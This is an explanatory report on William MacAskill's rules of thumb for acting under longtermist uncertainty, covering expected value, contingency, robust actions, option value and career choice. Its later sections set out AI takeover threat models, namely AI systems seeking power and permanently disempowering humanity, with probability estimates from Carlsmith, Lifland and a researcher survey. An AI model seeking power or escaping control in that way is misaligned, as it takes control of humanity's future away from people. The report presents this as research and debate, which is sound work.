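# MacAskill's rules of thumb for acting under longtermist uncertainty

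## Why the book offers rules instead of a calculation

William MacAskill, a Scottish philosopher, was an associate professor at the University of Oxford when he published *What We Owe the Future* in August 2022. He co-founded effective altruism, a research field and social movement that looks for the best ways to help others, and several of its organisations, including Giving What We Can and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. The book defends longtermism for a general audience. Longtermism is the view that making the long-term future go better is one of the main moral priorities of the present day, while strong longtermism makes it the most important priority. MacAskill said on the podcast Clearer Thinking, in *Estimating the long-term impact of our actions today (with Will MacAskill)* (2022), that he thinks strong longtermism is more likely true than false, but the book defends only the weaker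 claim.

Michael Plant's critical review, *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future* (2023), lists three premises in MacAskill's argument: future people count, there could be lots of them, and we can make their lives go better. The argument relies heavily on the second premise. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill estimated that if humanity lasts only as long as a typical mammal species, about a thousand people will live in the future for every person alive today.

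MacAskill sees two ways to affect future lives. People can extend civilisation's lifespan by preventing extinction or permanent collapse, or they can improve the quality of life for however long civilisation lasts, mainly by influencing its values. The second way matters to him because of value lock-in, an event that makes a single value system persist for an extremely long time. He compares present society to molten glass, which is still easy to shape but likely to set, and he thinks advanced AI could make it set.

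In the final chapter, chapter 10, MacAskill turns to what readers should do and offers three rules of thumb. Earlier in the book he gives a method for estimating the long-term value of an action, but he does not use it to rank the options because the numbers it needs are rarely available for long-run questions.

### What the calculation needs

The method rests on expected value: the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If an action has n possible outcomes with values v and probabilities p, then

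expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

A project with a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 100 lives saved, which is higher than that of a project certain to save 50. The values need not be sums of money. MacAskill points out that if someone needs £1,000 for a life-saving operation, the first £1,000 is worth far more to them than a second.

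Poker is an easy case for this kind of reasoning because the player knows which cards are in the deck, so the calculation can cover every possible hand. In the endnotes to *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill calculates the chance of ending a round of Texas Hold'em with three of a kind. Of the 133,784,560 possible seven-card hands, 6,461,620 count as three of a kind, so the chance is 4.8 percent. It rises to 11.7 percent if the player's own two cards are a middling pair.

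MacAskill wants people to use numbers outside card games too, because words can leave it unclear how likely someone thinks an outcome is. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The general responsible for the phrase later said he had meant a 30 percent chance.

MacAskill breaks the long-run value of a state of affairs that an action brings about into three factors. Significance is the average value the state adds while it lasts, persistence is how long it lasts, and contingency is the extent to which it would not have come about anyway. His example is the extinction of the glyptodont, a South American relative of the armadillo that human hunters probably wiped out around 12,000 years ago. The significance of the extinction is how much worse the world is, at any one time, without glyptodonts.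 Its persistence is very high, since the species will probably never return. MacAskill guesses that its contingency was low, because if one band of hunters had spared the last animals, another would have killed them. The novel *Jane Eyre* has very high contingency, because nobody else would ever have written it if Charlotte Brontë had not.

The formal version compares the world in which someone acts (p) with the world in which they do not (q). Let V be the total value that the state of affairs contributes in each world and T the time it lasts there. Then

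significance = (V(p) − V(q)) / (T(p) − T(q))

persistence = T(p)

contingency = (T(p) − T(q)) / T(p)

The product of significance, persistence and contingency is V(p) − V(q), the difference the action makes. Suppose the hunters killed the last glyptodonts 12,000 years ago and others would have done so a century later. Counting up to today, persistence is 12,000 years and contingency is 100/12,000, or less than 1 percent. Multiplying these gives 100 years, so the hunters are responsible for a century without glyptodonts, however bad each year was.

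All three inputs are hard to estimate for the far future. Judging contingency requires knowing what would have happened otherwise, and scholars disagree about that even for well-documented events. MacAskill argues that the abolition of slavery was highly contingent, citing the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, who holds that the British antislavery movement "just as easily might never have occurred". The historian David Eltis thinks the spread of liberal ideas made abolition very likely. Plant doubts that early abolitionists could have brought it forward by more than 300 years, and he calls even that figure generous. Over a million years, the span in the subtitle of the book's British edition, abolition that would otherwise never have happened makes a difference for more than 3,000 times as long as abolition that came 300 years sooner.

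Estimating persistence requires forecasting over thousands or millions of years. Estimating significance requires a view of how good the future will be, and MacAskill disagrees about this with Toby Ord, a philosopher whose outlook he describes as very similar to his own. Ord thinks that if humanity avoids major catastrophe over the next few centuries, it has roughly an even chance of getting close to the best possible future. MacAskill puts the expected value of civilisation's survival at less than 1 percent of the best that humanity could feasibly achieve. Improving a future in which humanity survives could do little more than double its value on Ord's figure, but could multiply it more than a hundredfold on MacAskill's. This is why MacAskill sees so much more potential in changing civilisation's course than in prolonging it. The order of priorities therefore depends heavily on a guess for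 which there is very little evidence.

Estimating the average of each factor and multiplying the averages can also give the wrong expected value. Suppose a regime is equally likely to be mild and brief (1 unit of harm a year for 1 year) or terrible and long-lasting (10 units a year for 10 years). The expected harm is 50.5 units, but multiplying the average harm per year (5.5 units) by the average duration (5.5 years) gives only 30.25. MacAskill notes the problem and judges it minor for the book's purposes. In *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (2022), MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder call the framework a useful heuristic and accept that some decisions will need a different one.

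### Uncertainty in chapter 10

MacAskill opens chapter 10 of *What We Owe the Future* with the Aymara, an Andean people. Speakers of most languages describe the future as ahead of them, but Aymara speakers describe it as behind them, where they cannot see it, and the past, which they have seen, as in front. MacAskill suggests in the endnotes that this metaphor may come from Aymara grammar, which almost always requires speakers to mark whether they witnessed what they are asserting or learned it second-hand. He then turns to Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, who in 2002 distinguished known unknowns, the things people know they do not know, from unknown unknowns, the gaps they are unaware of.

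Both images illustrate what MacAskill calls deep uncertainty, in which people cannot confidently state the probabilities of the possible outcomes, or even list those outcomes. He observes that someone born in 1500 who set out to improve the present day would have had little idea what to do. People may not even know whether the overall effect of an action, such as speeding up the development of AI, is good or bad.

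His main evidence is a survey that Clarke and colleagues published in 2021. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, most of them at specialist institutes, and 75 (56 percent) replied. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, and to estimate how likely each of six scenarios was to have been the cause. In one, a single hostile system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. In another, many systems that developers have accidentally trained to seek influence fail catastrophically once they are powerful enough. In a third, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the goals people care about. The other three were a war made worse by AI, deliberate misuse, and "other scenarios".

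The median probability for each of the five named scenarios fell between 10 and 12.5 percent, and for "other scenarios" it was 20 percent. Individual researchers distinguished between the scenarios much more sharply. Nearly two-thirds gave a probability of 10 percent or less to at least three of them, and every scenario had at least one respondent who put it at 70 percent or more. For the single hostile system, the middle half of the answers ran from 5 to 20 percent, so a project that guarded against that scenario alone would have looked four times as valuable to a researcher at the top of that range as to one at the bottom, if they agreed on everything else. The respondents' median confidence in their answers was only 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die).

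The survey was conducted more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, and the same people might answer very differently now. Most of the sample came from organisations that already took the risk seriously, almost half of those contacted did not reply, and the scenarios overlap. The answers also give no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. But they do support the narrower point MacAskill needs, that the people who had thought longest about the danger could not agree on what form it would take.

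### Facts, values and the unimagined

"Uncertainty" covers several different problems here, and each damages an expected-value calculation in a different place.

Uncertainty about facts affects the probabilities in the calculation, and some of those facts could greatly change the result. MacAskill told Clearer Thinking that civilisation might face a yearly risk of extinction that nobody can remove. If that risk were only 0.1 percent, humanity's life expectancy would be about a thousand years, and most of the vast future on which longtermism depends would drop out of the calculation.

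Not every factual gap reflects deep uncertainty, though. Joshua Stein, in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, praises the book at its best as "an exercise in not knowing" but complains that MacAskill too often abandons the exercise. MacAskill presents longtermist funders as early to pandemic preparedness, with a first grant in 2015. Stein, who trained in global public health, replies that President Bush had set out a $7 billion plan for it in 2005. Stein's criticism is fair, because a specialist could have supplied the missing fact and deep uncertainty doesn't excuse failing to ask one.

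Uncertainty about values affects the other factor in each product. In *Moral uncertainty*, Benjamin Todd (2021) separates doubt about matters of fact, such as whether it will rain tomorrow, from doubt about moral claims, such as how much weight the interests of future generations deserve. No forecast can settle moral doubts. MacAskill holds that adding happy people to the world makes it better, but Plant points out that many philosophers think it is roughly neutral. If they are right, preventing extinction loses much of the value MacAskill assigns to it, though the deaths of people already alive would still be a disaster.

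The last problem is unawareness: failing to conceive of some outcomes at all, so that the calculation omits them and nobody can tell which are missing. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, discusses this separately from the difficulty of choosing precise probabilities. The survey gives some indication of how large the problem is. "Other scenarios" had the highest median of the six options, and most of the scenarios that respondents described under it had no public write-up. Opinion about known dangers has also changed. MacAskill recalled on Clearer Thinking that people worried about existential risk once considered nanotechnology the greatest threat, and that very few of them do now.

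### From calculation to rules

MacAskill still thinks expected value theory is the correct account of how to make decisions, setting aside puzzles about tiny probabilities of enormous value. He also thinks most people put numbers on their choices far too rarely. In a long endnote to *What We Owe the Future*, he gives his own estimates, including a more than 10 percent chance that value lock-in happens this century. He adds that he will probably disagree with several of them by the time the book is published.

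MacAskill's doubts are about people with limited minds following the theory to the letter. They can't assign an exact probability to every way the world could go, as a perfect reasoner would. They have only a few guesses, and the errors in those guesses don't simply cancel out. His example is the optimizer's curse. Suppose a funder compares ten projects that are all truly worth 100 units, using estimates whose random errors have a standard deviation of 20. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 130. The funder will choose that project and overrate it by about 30% on average, because a lucky error put it on top. Noisier estimates lead to more overrating, and estimates about the far future are extremely noisy.

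MacAskill therefore recommends calculating and then comparing the result with rules that have worked well in practice, even if this means choosing an action with a lower calculated expected value. One could object that a rule of thumb is also a guess, based on the same poor knowledge of the future. He answers that rules can reflect experience of what tends to turn out well, including in situations that nobody foresaw. How far that experience applies to a future unlike anything in the past is debatable.

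His model is an expedition into unknown country, whose members cannot say what they will meet but can still prepare in ways that would help almost anywhere. From it he takes three rules:

- Take robustly good actions: prefer what does good across a wide range of ways the future could go.
- Build up options: prefer what leaves more courses of action open later, when people may know better which to choose.
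- Learn more: put time and money into finding out what would improve the long-run future, and into checking whether present priorities are right.

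## How to apply the three rules

### Robustly good actions

In MacAskill's expedition analogy, the robustly good choice is to pack tinder, matches, a sharp knife and first aid supplies. In an interview with Publishers Weekly, he described the rule as choosing actions "we can be comparatively confident are good". The rule requires only comparative confidence because nobody can be certain.

To apply the rule, a person lists some very different ways the future could go and asks whether the action would help or do harm in each. Rational Animations' *We can make the future a million years from now go better*, a video script that draws on the book, treats an action as safe to take if the futures where it turns out well vastly outnumber those where it turns out badly. Because one terrible outcome can outweigh many mildly good ones, the list should also record how bad the bad cases are.

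MacAskill's model case is replacing fossil fuels with clean energy. The script gives several reasons for doing this, which apply in different futures. Air pollution causes 3.6 million early deaths a year, so clean energy saves lives soon, even if climate change turns out to be mild. If climate change turns out to be severe, clean energy limits the warming. Work on it also speeds up innovation, which makes long technological stagnation less likely. If civilisation ever collapses, the survivors will find more coal in the ground. MacAskill uses clean energy as a baseline, so other projects for the long-run future should look at least as good.

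Saving coal could help survivors because nearly every country that industrialised relied on it at first. Argentina, Brazil and the Philippines are among the few exceptions. The endnotes to *What We Owe the Future* indicate how much is left. The coal at a single American mine, North Antelope Rochelle, holds about 24 exajoules of energy, more than half of what the world used between 1800 and 1850. In 2010 the world's surface coal held about 7,800 exajoules, slightly more than all the fossil energy people used from 1800 to 1980.

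That much coal sounds like plenty for one recovery, but it may have to serve for several. MacAskill imagines someone who gives 90 percent credence to the view that civilisation has a 1 percent chance of collapsing in the century after reaching today's technology, and 10 percent to the view that the chance is 40 percent. Overall, they put the probability of a collapse at about 5 percent. If one happens, they should move most of their credence to the more pessimistic view, and the probability of a second collapse after a recovery rises to about 33 percent. These numbers are only illustrative.

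Pandemic preparedness is on MacAskill's list because some defences work regardless of the pathogen. He told 80,000 Hours that he was especially excited about far-UVC, a narrow band of ultraviolet light that might sterilise the air and surfaces of occupied rooms. It destroys pathogens physically, so someone designing a new virus could not necessarily get around it. It would also reduce ordinary respiratory disease. He stressed that the technology was at a very early stage. Another of his examples is screening wastewater around the world for unfamiliar viruses and bacteria.

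Disaster preparedness works similarly. The organisation ALLFED develops ways of producing food without sunlight, which would help if a nuclear war, a huge volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact darkened the sky.

Most people can contribute to such work only with money or votes. In 2018 Founders Pledge, which advises donors, estimated that the Clean Air Task Force, a group that campaigns for neglected clean technologies, had prevented a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions for roughly every dollar it spent. At that price, about $8 a year would offset the emissions of an average British consumer. MacAskill expects readers to doubt this and explains that advocacy can redirect far larger government budgets. Still, the true cost is probably higher, because the optimizer's curse is likely to affect an estimate for a charity that someone picked out as exceptional, but the donation could be worth making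 even at many times the price.

### The German nuclear phase-out

Germany's environmental movement is a useful test of the rules because it did both good and serious harm. MacAskill credits the German Greens with increasing support for solar power. But they also campaigned to close the country's nuclear plants, and coal largely replaced the lost electricity. In an endnote, he cites an estimate that the extra air pollution killed 1,100 people a year.

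The estimate comes from a 2019 draft by the economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha. The final version, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), puts the social cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from early deaths. They argue that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile.

*The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a later analysis of hourly electricity data, gives a lower death toll. It attributes 5,800 avoidable deaths and 230 million tons of greenhouse gas emissions to the closure of 17 plants since 2011. That is an average of fewer than 500 deaths a year through 2023, less than half the earlier estimate. By either estimate, the closures did more harm than good to public health.

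A reader of the Rational Animations script objected that nobody can compare a supposedly good deed with the world in which it never happened. Researchers can estimate that world for a power grid over a decade. According to the later analysis, fossil fuels would have supplied 27 percent of Germany's electricity in 2023, instead of 47 percent, if the nuclear plants had stayed open. Researchers have no such data for effects a thousand years away, and some critics doubt that any action is robustly good on that timescale.

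Replacing nuclear plants with coal fails almost every test that clean energy passes, because it worsens air pollution, adds to warming and uses up coal that survivors might need. People could have seen the problem by asking what would replace the nuclear power. Solar and wind power vary with the weather, and most of the models MacAskill consulted suggest that a reliable low-carbon grid needs at least 20 percent of its electricity from sources that operators can control. Nuclear power is one of the few such sources, and he judges it about as safe as solar and wind per unit of energy.

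The movement's overall record may still be good if its support for solar power helped make panels cheaper around the world. But a donor who can support solar power separately doesn't need to accept the nuclear closures too. The safest way to use the rule is to test each specific action, along with whatever will replace what it removes, because a goal like "supporting the environment" is too broad to test.

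### Building options

MacAskill compares acting under uncertainty to an expedition. Travellers who are unsure where their destination lies should choose routes that leave many paths open and avoid ravines they can't climb out of. Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until you know more. For one person, building options usually means acquiring skills, savings and contacts useful in many kinds of work. For a civilisation, it means avoiding decisions that later generations cannot reverse.

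The rule to keep options open overlaps with the rule to take robustly good actions. A Happier World, a video channel that summarised the chapter, gives free speech as an example of a robustly good action, because open debate makes it harder for bad values to become locked in. Its example of keeping options open is the rapid closure of coal plants, because a collapsed civilisation could still burn the coal left in the ground. Each example could easily illustrate the other rule. The overlap does little harm, since an action that satisfies both rules has more in its favour.

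For MacAskill, the most important option is the freedom to change a society's values. As Stein summarises the argument, people today should not impose their judgments on descendants who will probably understand more than they do. John Adams, the second US president, expected American institutions to last for thousands of years and warned that if they began badly, only an accident could put them right. A founder who shared his worry and followed MacAskill's rule would make the constitution amendable.

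MacAskill has since developed this idea. His essay *How to Make the Future Better*, part of the research organisation Forethought's August 2025 series *Better Futures*, recommends delaying events that risk forcing civilisation onto a single path. The series lists "explicitly temporary commitments" among the ways to do so. For example, a treaty on the ownership of resources in space could expire after 30 years, so that a later generation would have to decide again.

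Stein points out that openness is itself a controversial value, which future generations may regret. He still thinks it is the most prudent choice. One reason to agree is that a society can decide to become less open later, but may never be able to reconsider values it has locked in.

A harder problem for the rule of keeping options open is that a society free to improve its values can also make them worse. If the abolition of slavery depended as much on chance as MacAskill believes, slavery could return, and most people would want the ban to be as permanent as possible. The rule works best where people have good reason to think they may be wrong, so it gives little reason to keep slavery available as an option.

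Options also take money or effort to maintain, and they are worth nothing if nobody uses them. Someone who collects qualifications "to keep doors open" should be able to name a decision that the next one will help with, and roughly when they will make it. An option's value also depends on how well it is maintained. In 1790 Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to be fully paid out after 200 years. By 1990 Boston's fund had grown to about $5 million, and Philadelphia's to only $2.3 million.

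### Learning more

The expedition can also climb a hill to see the land ahead, or send scouts down several routes before the whole party commits to one. Climbing the hill represents research, and sending scouts represents small trials. The value of the information is how much it is likely to improve the decision, before subtracting the resources spent on learning. If no possible finding would change the decision, the information has no value for that decision.

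Research on the ozone layer proved extremely valuable. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published work linking CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, to the destruction of ozone. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricted these gases, came into force in 1989. Emissions have since fallen close to zero, and the ozone hole began to shrink around 2005. The discovery would have been worth much less without substitutes for CFCs, which made it possible for governments to act. The substitutes cost two to three times as much in the short term, but five companies dominated the market and the trade was worth only about $600 million.

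MacAskill thinks researchers have neglected the worst climate scenarios, even though these matter most for the long-run future. He told Publishers Weekly that burning all recoverable fossil fuels would probably warm the world by about seven degrees. Most research on the effects of climate change considers no more than four or five degrees of warming. A Happier World also uses climate modelling as its example of learning more.

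His endnotes contain an example of how such research can change a conclusion. A 2016 simulation found that a planet would enter a "moist greenhouse" state, in which it could eventually lose its oceans, once carbon dioxide reached 1,520 parts per million. Burning all fossil fuels would bring the Earth to about 1,600. But the simulated planet started six degrees warmer than the Earth, so the real threshold must be considerably higher. Anyone who compared only the two carbon dioxide figures would miss this and conclude that humanity could make the planet uninhabitable. A few hours' reading is enough to discover the difference, which removes one of the most frightening reasons for action but leaves the ordinary ones in place.

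Some discoveries change more than a single estimate. In *Crucial Considerations*, Nick Bostrom imagines someone steering by a compass who learns that the needle may have turned an unknown number of times, which leaves them no reason to trust their earlier reasoning about which way to go. This is a strong argument for looking for such discoveries before taking an irreversible step. Taken too far, though, it would justify never acting, because there could always be another discovery to make. It helps to write down, before a study begins, which results would change the plan and when the decision has to be made. If that date keeps moving, the study is probably being used to put off the decision.

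### When the rules conflict

An example invented for this report helps show how the rules can conflict. A funder who thinks a certain theory has a 60 percent chance of being true can support one of two plans. Plan A, the bold one, gains 10 units of value if the theory is true and loses 12 if it is false. Plan B, the robust one, gains 2 units either way.

expected value of A = 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2

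expected value of B = 2

B is better, but not by much. If the funder thought the theory had a 65 percent chance of being true, A would be better. Few people can tell a 60 percent chance from a 65 percent chance on a question about the far future, which is a good reason to prefer a plan whose value doesn't depend on whether the theory is true.

Now suppose a study costing 1 unit would show for certain whether the theory is true. The funder could then choose A if it is true and B if it is false.

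expected value of learning first = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 − 1 = 5.8

This is almost three times the value of choosing B immediately. Before subtracting its cost, the information is worth 4.8 units (6.8 minus 2). The funder also has a 60 percent chance of choosing the bold plan, which a strict preference for robust actions would have ruled out at the start.

The study is so valuable partly because B stays available. If B disappeared in the meantime, a funder who learned that the theory was false could only do nothing, and the expected value of learning first would fall to 5. It would therefore be worth giving up as much as 0.8 units to keep B open.

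Real studies are sometimes wrong. If this one were right only 80 percent of the time, whether or not the theory was true, learning first would still be worth 3.72 units. If it were right less than about 63 percent of the time, the funder would do better to skip the study and choose B.

Delay can be a bigger problem. Let r be the probability that the chance to act vanishes during the study and leaves the funder with nothing. Learning first is better than choosing B immediately only if

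(1 − r) × 6.8 − 1 > 2

which means that r must be below about 56 percent. Above that, learning more and taking a robustly good action conflict, and the funder should act. But if only A might vanish and B would certainly remain, the funder could accept a risk of up to about 79 percent. A secure fallback makes it safer to spend time learning.

This assumes that the funder can put numbers on the risks, which is difficult under deep uncertainty. Even so, the example shows which questions to ask: how likely the opportunity is to disappear, what will be left if it does, and whether the study is good enough to change the choice. Sometimes the rules don't conflict. A city that screens its wastewater gets earlier warning of an outbreak and learns which pathogens are spreading, and it can improve ventilation at the same time.

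### The career version

For careers, MacAskill reverses the order of the rules, putting learning first, then building options, then doing good. He thinks that, for most people, choosing a career affects their impact on the world far more than any other decision. People starting a career know little about which work suits them, and anything they find out can improve every year that follows. They also usually have few skills to offer yet, so they give up less impact by waiting than they would later.

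Learning here means trying out promising paths in ways that take little time or effort. A Time briefing on the book describes MacAskill's approach as treating a career like an experiment, with hypotheses to test and revise. A student considering research could spend a summer assisting a researcher before committing to a doctorate. MacAskill thinks it reasonable to spend 5 to 15 percent of a career exploring, or about two to six years out of forty.

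He defends the lower figure with a comparison. People happily spend six minutes discussing where to go for a two-hour dinner, which is 5 percent of the time the dinner takes. The same share of an 80,000-hour career is 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work. The comparison makes the number seem more reasonable, but it doesn't show that the number is right. A better test is how much the exploration has to achieve. If someone explores for four years and does no good during that time, the remaining 36 years must be about 11 percent more valuable to make up for it. For six years, the figure is about 18 percent. Gains of that size are easy to reach if some careers do several times as much good as others, but hard to reach if the person would have ended up in much the same job anyway.

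To build options, MacAskill advises people to pursue a path that could go extremely well, even if success is unlikely, and to keep a backup plan. This is bolder than just keeping every option open. He recommends skills that are useful for many problems, such as running organisations, communicating and starting new projects. A would-be politician who learns to manage a large staff can still run a charity after losing an election.

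The last step is to use those skills on the most pressing problems. MacAskill adds that personal fit matters at every step, because people do more good in work they enjoy and are more likely to stay in it. This timetable works only if the opportunities will still be there after several years of preparation. Someone who expects the decisive events within the next decade, as many people who work on AI do, has reason to explore for months instead of years.

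## What the rules say about AI risk

### Problems with more unknowns

Clean energy does well on MacAskill's test of robustness because people know roughly what it does. He treats AI and war between great powers as harder cases, in which people should build options and learn more before they commit to a plan. The researchers in the Clarke survey disagreed about which kind of AI catastrophe to expect. With war, the goal is easy to agree on, and in the endnotes to *What We Owe The Future* MacAskill lists reducing the risk of a great-power war among the actions that look good on many worldviews, but the means are hard to choose. For example, nobody can be sure in advance whether a new alliance would deter an attack or provoke one.

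Building options was also cheap, at least for AI. In 2021 AI safety and governance had perhaps 120 researchers or a few more, and the field's main funder gave tens of millions of dollars a year. By comparison, philanthropists spent between $5 billion and $9 billion on climate change in 2019. In such a small field, a few more trained people could make a large difference, whichever danger turned out to be real.

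MacAskill wrote in 2022 that the number of open questions made him more positive about building up resources to use "in decades' time" than about acting at once. His example of acting at once was policy work that matters only if people soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can match humans at most kinds of intellectual work. He especially favoured building a movement of careful and humble people who want to improve the long-term future. This advice depended on the assumption that decades were available.

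### Whether to speed up AI

MacAskill gives accelerating AI development as an example of an action that could be good or bad overall. In the book, he wrote "I just don't know" about which it would be.

The argument for developing AI faster starts from the risk of technological stagnation. If progress stalls, civilisation could spend centuries able to engineer deadly pathogens but unable to defend itself against them, and every extra century adds to the chance of extinction. AI could prevent this by doing research that a shrinking population no longer can. The newsletter article *AI acceleration* quotes a paper on technology in general, which similarly concludes that people who care about long-term survival should usually want faster development.

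The argument for slowing AI development is that it would give researchers time to learn how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, give governments time to prepare, and delay any lock-in of values through AI. The same article cites the economist Chad Jones, who finds that people who care a lot about risk should be very cautious about advancing AI just for economic benefits.

AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists some objections to slowing AI progress. Some critics think a delay would only postpone disaster by a few years, or would require convincing impossibly many people. Others think slowing down would make things worse, because fast progress now may be smoother, and smoothness may matter more for safety than having more years.

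If we don't know whether faster AI progress is good or bad overall, neither speeding it up nor slowing it down is robustly good. A cautious person would look for work that helps at either speed, such as research on controlling AI systems. The rule about options gives some support to slowing down, because a society that waits can usually speed up later but can't uninvent a dangerous system. That holds only if the delay doesn't turn into stagnation. MacAskill thinks stagnation could be hard to escape, because a single global culture might turn against science and a falling population would have fewer people to restart growth. Someone who wants to learn more would benefit most from facts that could settle whether faster progress is good, especially how likely AI is to escape control and how long stagnation would last.

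### How the estimates change the answer

In endnote 2.22, MacAskill estimated a 35 percent chance of a century of slowing growth that tends towards stagnation, a 30 percent chance of faster growth than today's, a 25 percent chance of growth at about the present rate, and a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills billions. In the same endnote, he put the chance of AI takeover this century, in which AI systems with goals their makers did not intend gain control over humanity's future, at around 3 percent.

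The forecaster Eli Lifland (2022), in *My take on What We Owe the Future*, almost reversed the two main figures.

| | MacAskill | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover this century | about 3% | about 35% |
| Stagnation this century | 35% | 5% |
| Expected length of stagnation | over 1,000 years | 600 years |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | about 33%, as Lifland infers | about 80% |

Lifland built the takeover figure from six steps in a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, giving each a probability that assumes the earlier ones happened. The first three steps are that by 2100 people can build AI systems that plan and that outperform humans at gaining power (80 percent), that there are strong incentives to build them (85 percent), and that safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive (75 percent). In the last three, some of the systems seek power and do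 more than a trillion dollars of damage (90 percent), the systems together permanently disempower humanity (80 percent), and this destroys most of the future's value (95 percent).

0.80 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 0.35

Small disagreements about each step can lead to very different totals when the probabilities are multiplied. Lifland's six probabilities average about 84 percent. Someone who gave each step 56 percent would end up at 3 percent, MacAskill's figure, without thinking any single step unlikely. Carlsmith first estimated the total at 5 percent, then raised it to above 10 percent by May 2022. Samotsvety, a forecasting group that included Lifland, estimated 25 percent, and Lifland could imagine settling anywhere between 10 and 90 percent after more thought.

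The disagreement about stagnation comes largely from disagreement about AI. An 80 percent chance of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy, leaves at most a 20 percent chance of stagnation. Lifland got MacAskill's 33 percent by adding 30 percent for faster growth and 3 percent for takeover. That figure may be too low. In another endnote, MacAskill summarised the available forecasts as giving perhaps a 10 percent chance of AGI by 2036 and a 50 percent chance by 2050, and AGI might arrive without an economic explosion.

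A rough calculation shows why MacAskill could not decide about speed and Lifland could. Suppose the risk of extinction is 1 percent in each century of stagnation, which is the top of MacAskill's range for the risk this century from causes other than AI takeover. As an illustration, he gives stagnation a 90 percent chance of lasting a couple of centuries and a 10 percent chance of lasting ten thousand years.

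extinction risk if stagnation happens = 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 63% ≈ 8%

extinction risk from stagnation overall = 0.35 × 8% ≈ 3%

On these figures, stagnation is about as dangerous as AI takeover. A policy that raised the chance of takeover by a tenth and lowered the chance of stagnation by a tenth would do about as much harm as good. On Lifland's figures, stagnation adds about 0.3 percent and takeover 35 percent, so the same policy would do more than a hundred times as much harm as good.

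The balance on MacAskill's numbers is fragile. At the bottom of his range, 0.1 percent a century, takeover is more than seven times as dangerous as stagnation, and speeding up looks bad on his estimates too. The calculation also treats takeover as being as bad as extinction. MacAskill thinks it is an open question how good a civilisation run by AI would be, while Lifland is at least 95 percent confident it would be bad.

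Other actions also rank differently. MacAskill wants to keep technological progress going, which Lifland considers roughly neutral. MacAskill takes seriously the loss of surface coal over the next few centuries, but Lifland is more than 90 percent sure that AI and other technologies will have transformed the world before the coal runs out. If so, the argument that coal could help a collapsed civilisation recover is much weaker. Clean energy is still robustly good, because air pollution kills people now. An action is more robust if it looks good on other people's probabilities as well as one's own, and accelerating AI does not meet that standard.

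### What comes first

Lifland also complained that readers could finish the book without knowing what matters most. They might think that reducing AI risk, maintaining technological progress and speeding up clean energy are about equally important. The estimates that would help them were in the middle of a long endnote. Lifland predicted that about a quarter of the people who joined effective altruism through the book would feel misled when they learned that most longtermists considered AI the top priority.

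MacAskill had already answered similar criticism in online comments, which Lifland reproduces. He agreed that ranking the causes would have made the book more helpful, but said he was limited by time and space. A ranking would take "another few books" and might soon be out of date. He said he wrote Chapters 2 to 7 for people who think it crazy to suppose that anyone can improve the long-term future, and wanted to show them many ways to do it. He also mentioned that AI risk did not do well in tests of public reactions.

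That explains the omission, but the advice still has a gap. MacAskill wrote in the same comments that he, like most people working on existential risk, thought the large majority of the risk came from AI. This matches his endnote, which puts the risk of AI takeover at 3 percent, between 3 and 30 times his figure for all other ways civilisation might end this century. A reader who follows his career advice eventually has to choose a pressing problem, and would choose better knowing this.

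Still, MacAskill says in endnote 2.22 that he is much more concerned about people locking in bad human values than about AI takeover. Forethought, which he later co-founded, has published illustrative numbers that help explain this view. Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving, and a surviving civilisation would achieve 10 percent of the value it could. Removing all risk to survival would gain 20 percent of 10 percent, or 2 percent of the value of the best feasible future. Making the surviving civilisation as good as possible would gain 80 percent of the missing 90 percent, or 72 percent, which is 36 times as much. The ratio depends on both guesses, and would fall to 9 if the chance of survival were 50 percent.

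### Moving to AI full-time

When MacAskill announced that he would leave the board of the charity Effective Ventures UK after 11 years, he said he would keep studying global priorities in light of "astonishing (and terrifying) developments in AI". He left his Oxford post in 2024. By 2025 he was working on what he called AGI preparedness, which meant looking for other problems advanced AI could cause that are about as important as AI takeover and that few people are working on.

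MacAskill explained the change in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He had come to take seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, followed by an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. Earlier he had trusted long-run trends, which made it seem very unlikely that he was living at a pivotal moment. He then compared that approach with the predictions of people who reasoned from the details of each case, and thought those people had done better on the coronavirus, solar power and AI. He kept no formal record, so he may have remembered their successes more easily than their failures. He also acknowledged that the forecasters with the best track records did not share many of his new views.

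MacAskill also gave a reason to value learning, based on his own experience. In 2012 and 2013 he attended seminars for Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and was frustrated by how far they were from anything practical. He now thinks that early research was enormously influential, and hopes that similar work on other neglected problems could be too.

In the interview, MacAskill imagined a century of technological progress compressed into ten years. If that had begun in 1925, the Manhattan Project would have taken three months to produce the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted little more than a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, thought that leaders with only 24 hours would probably have made much riskier decisions. Human judgment would not speed up with the technology, so people would have little time to learn once the acceleration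 had begun.

### Keeping options open

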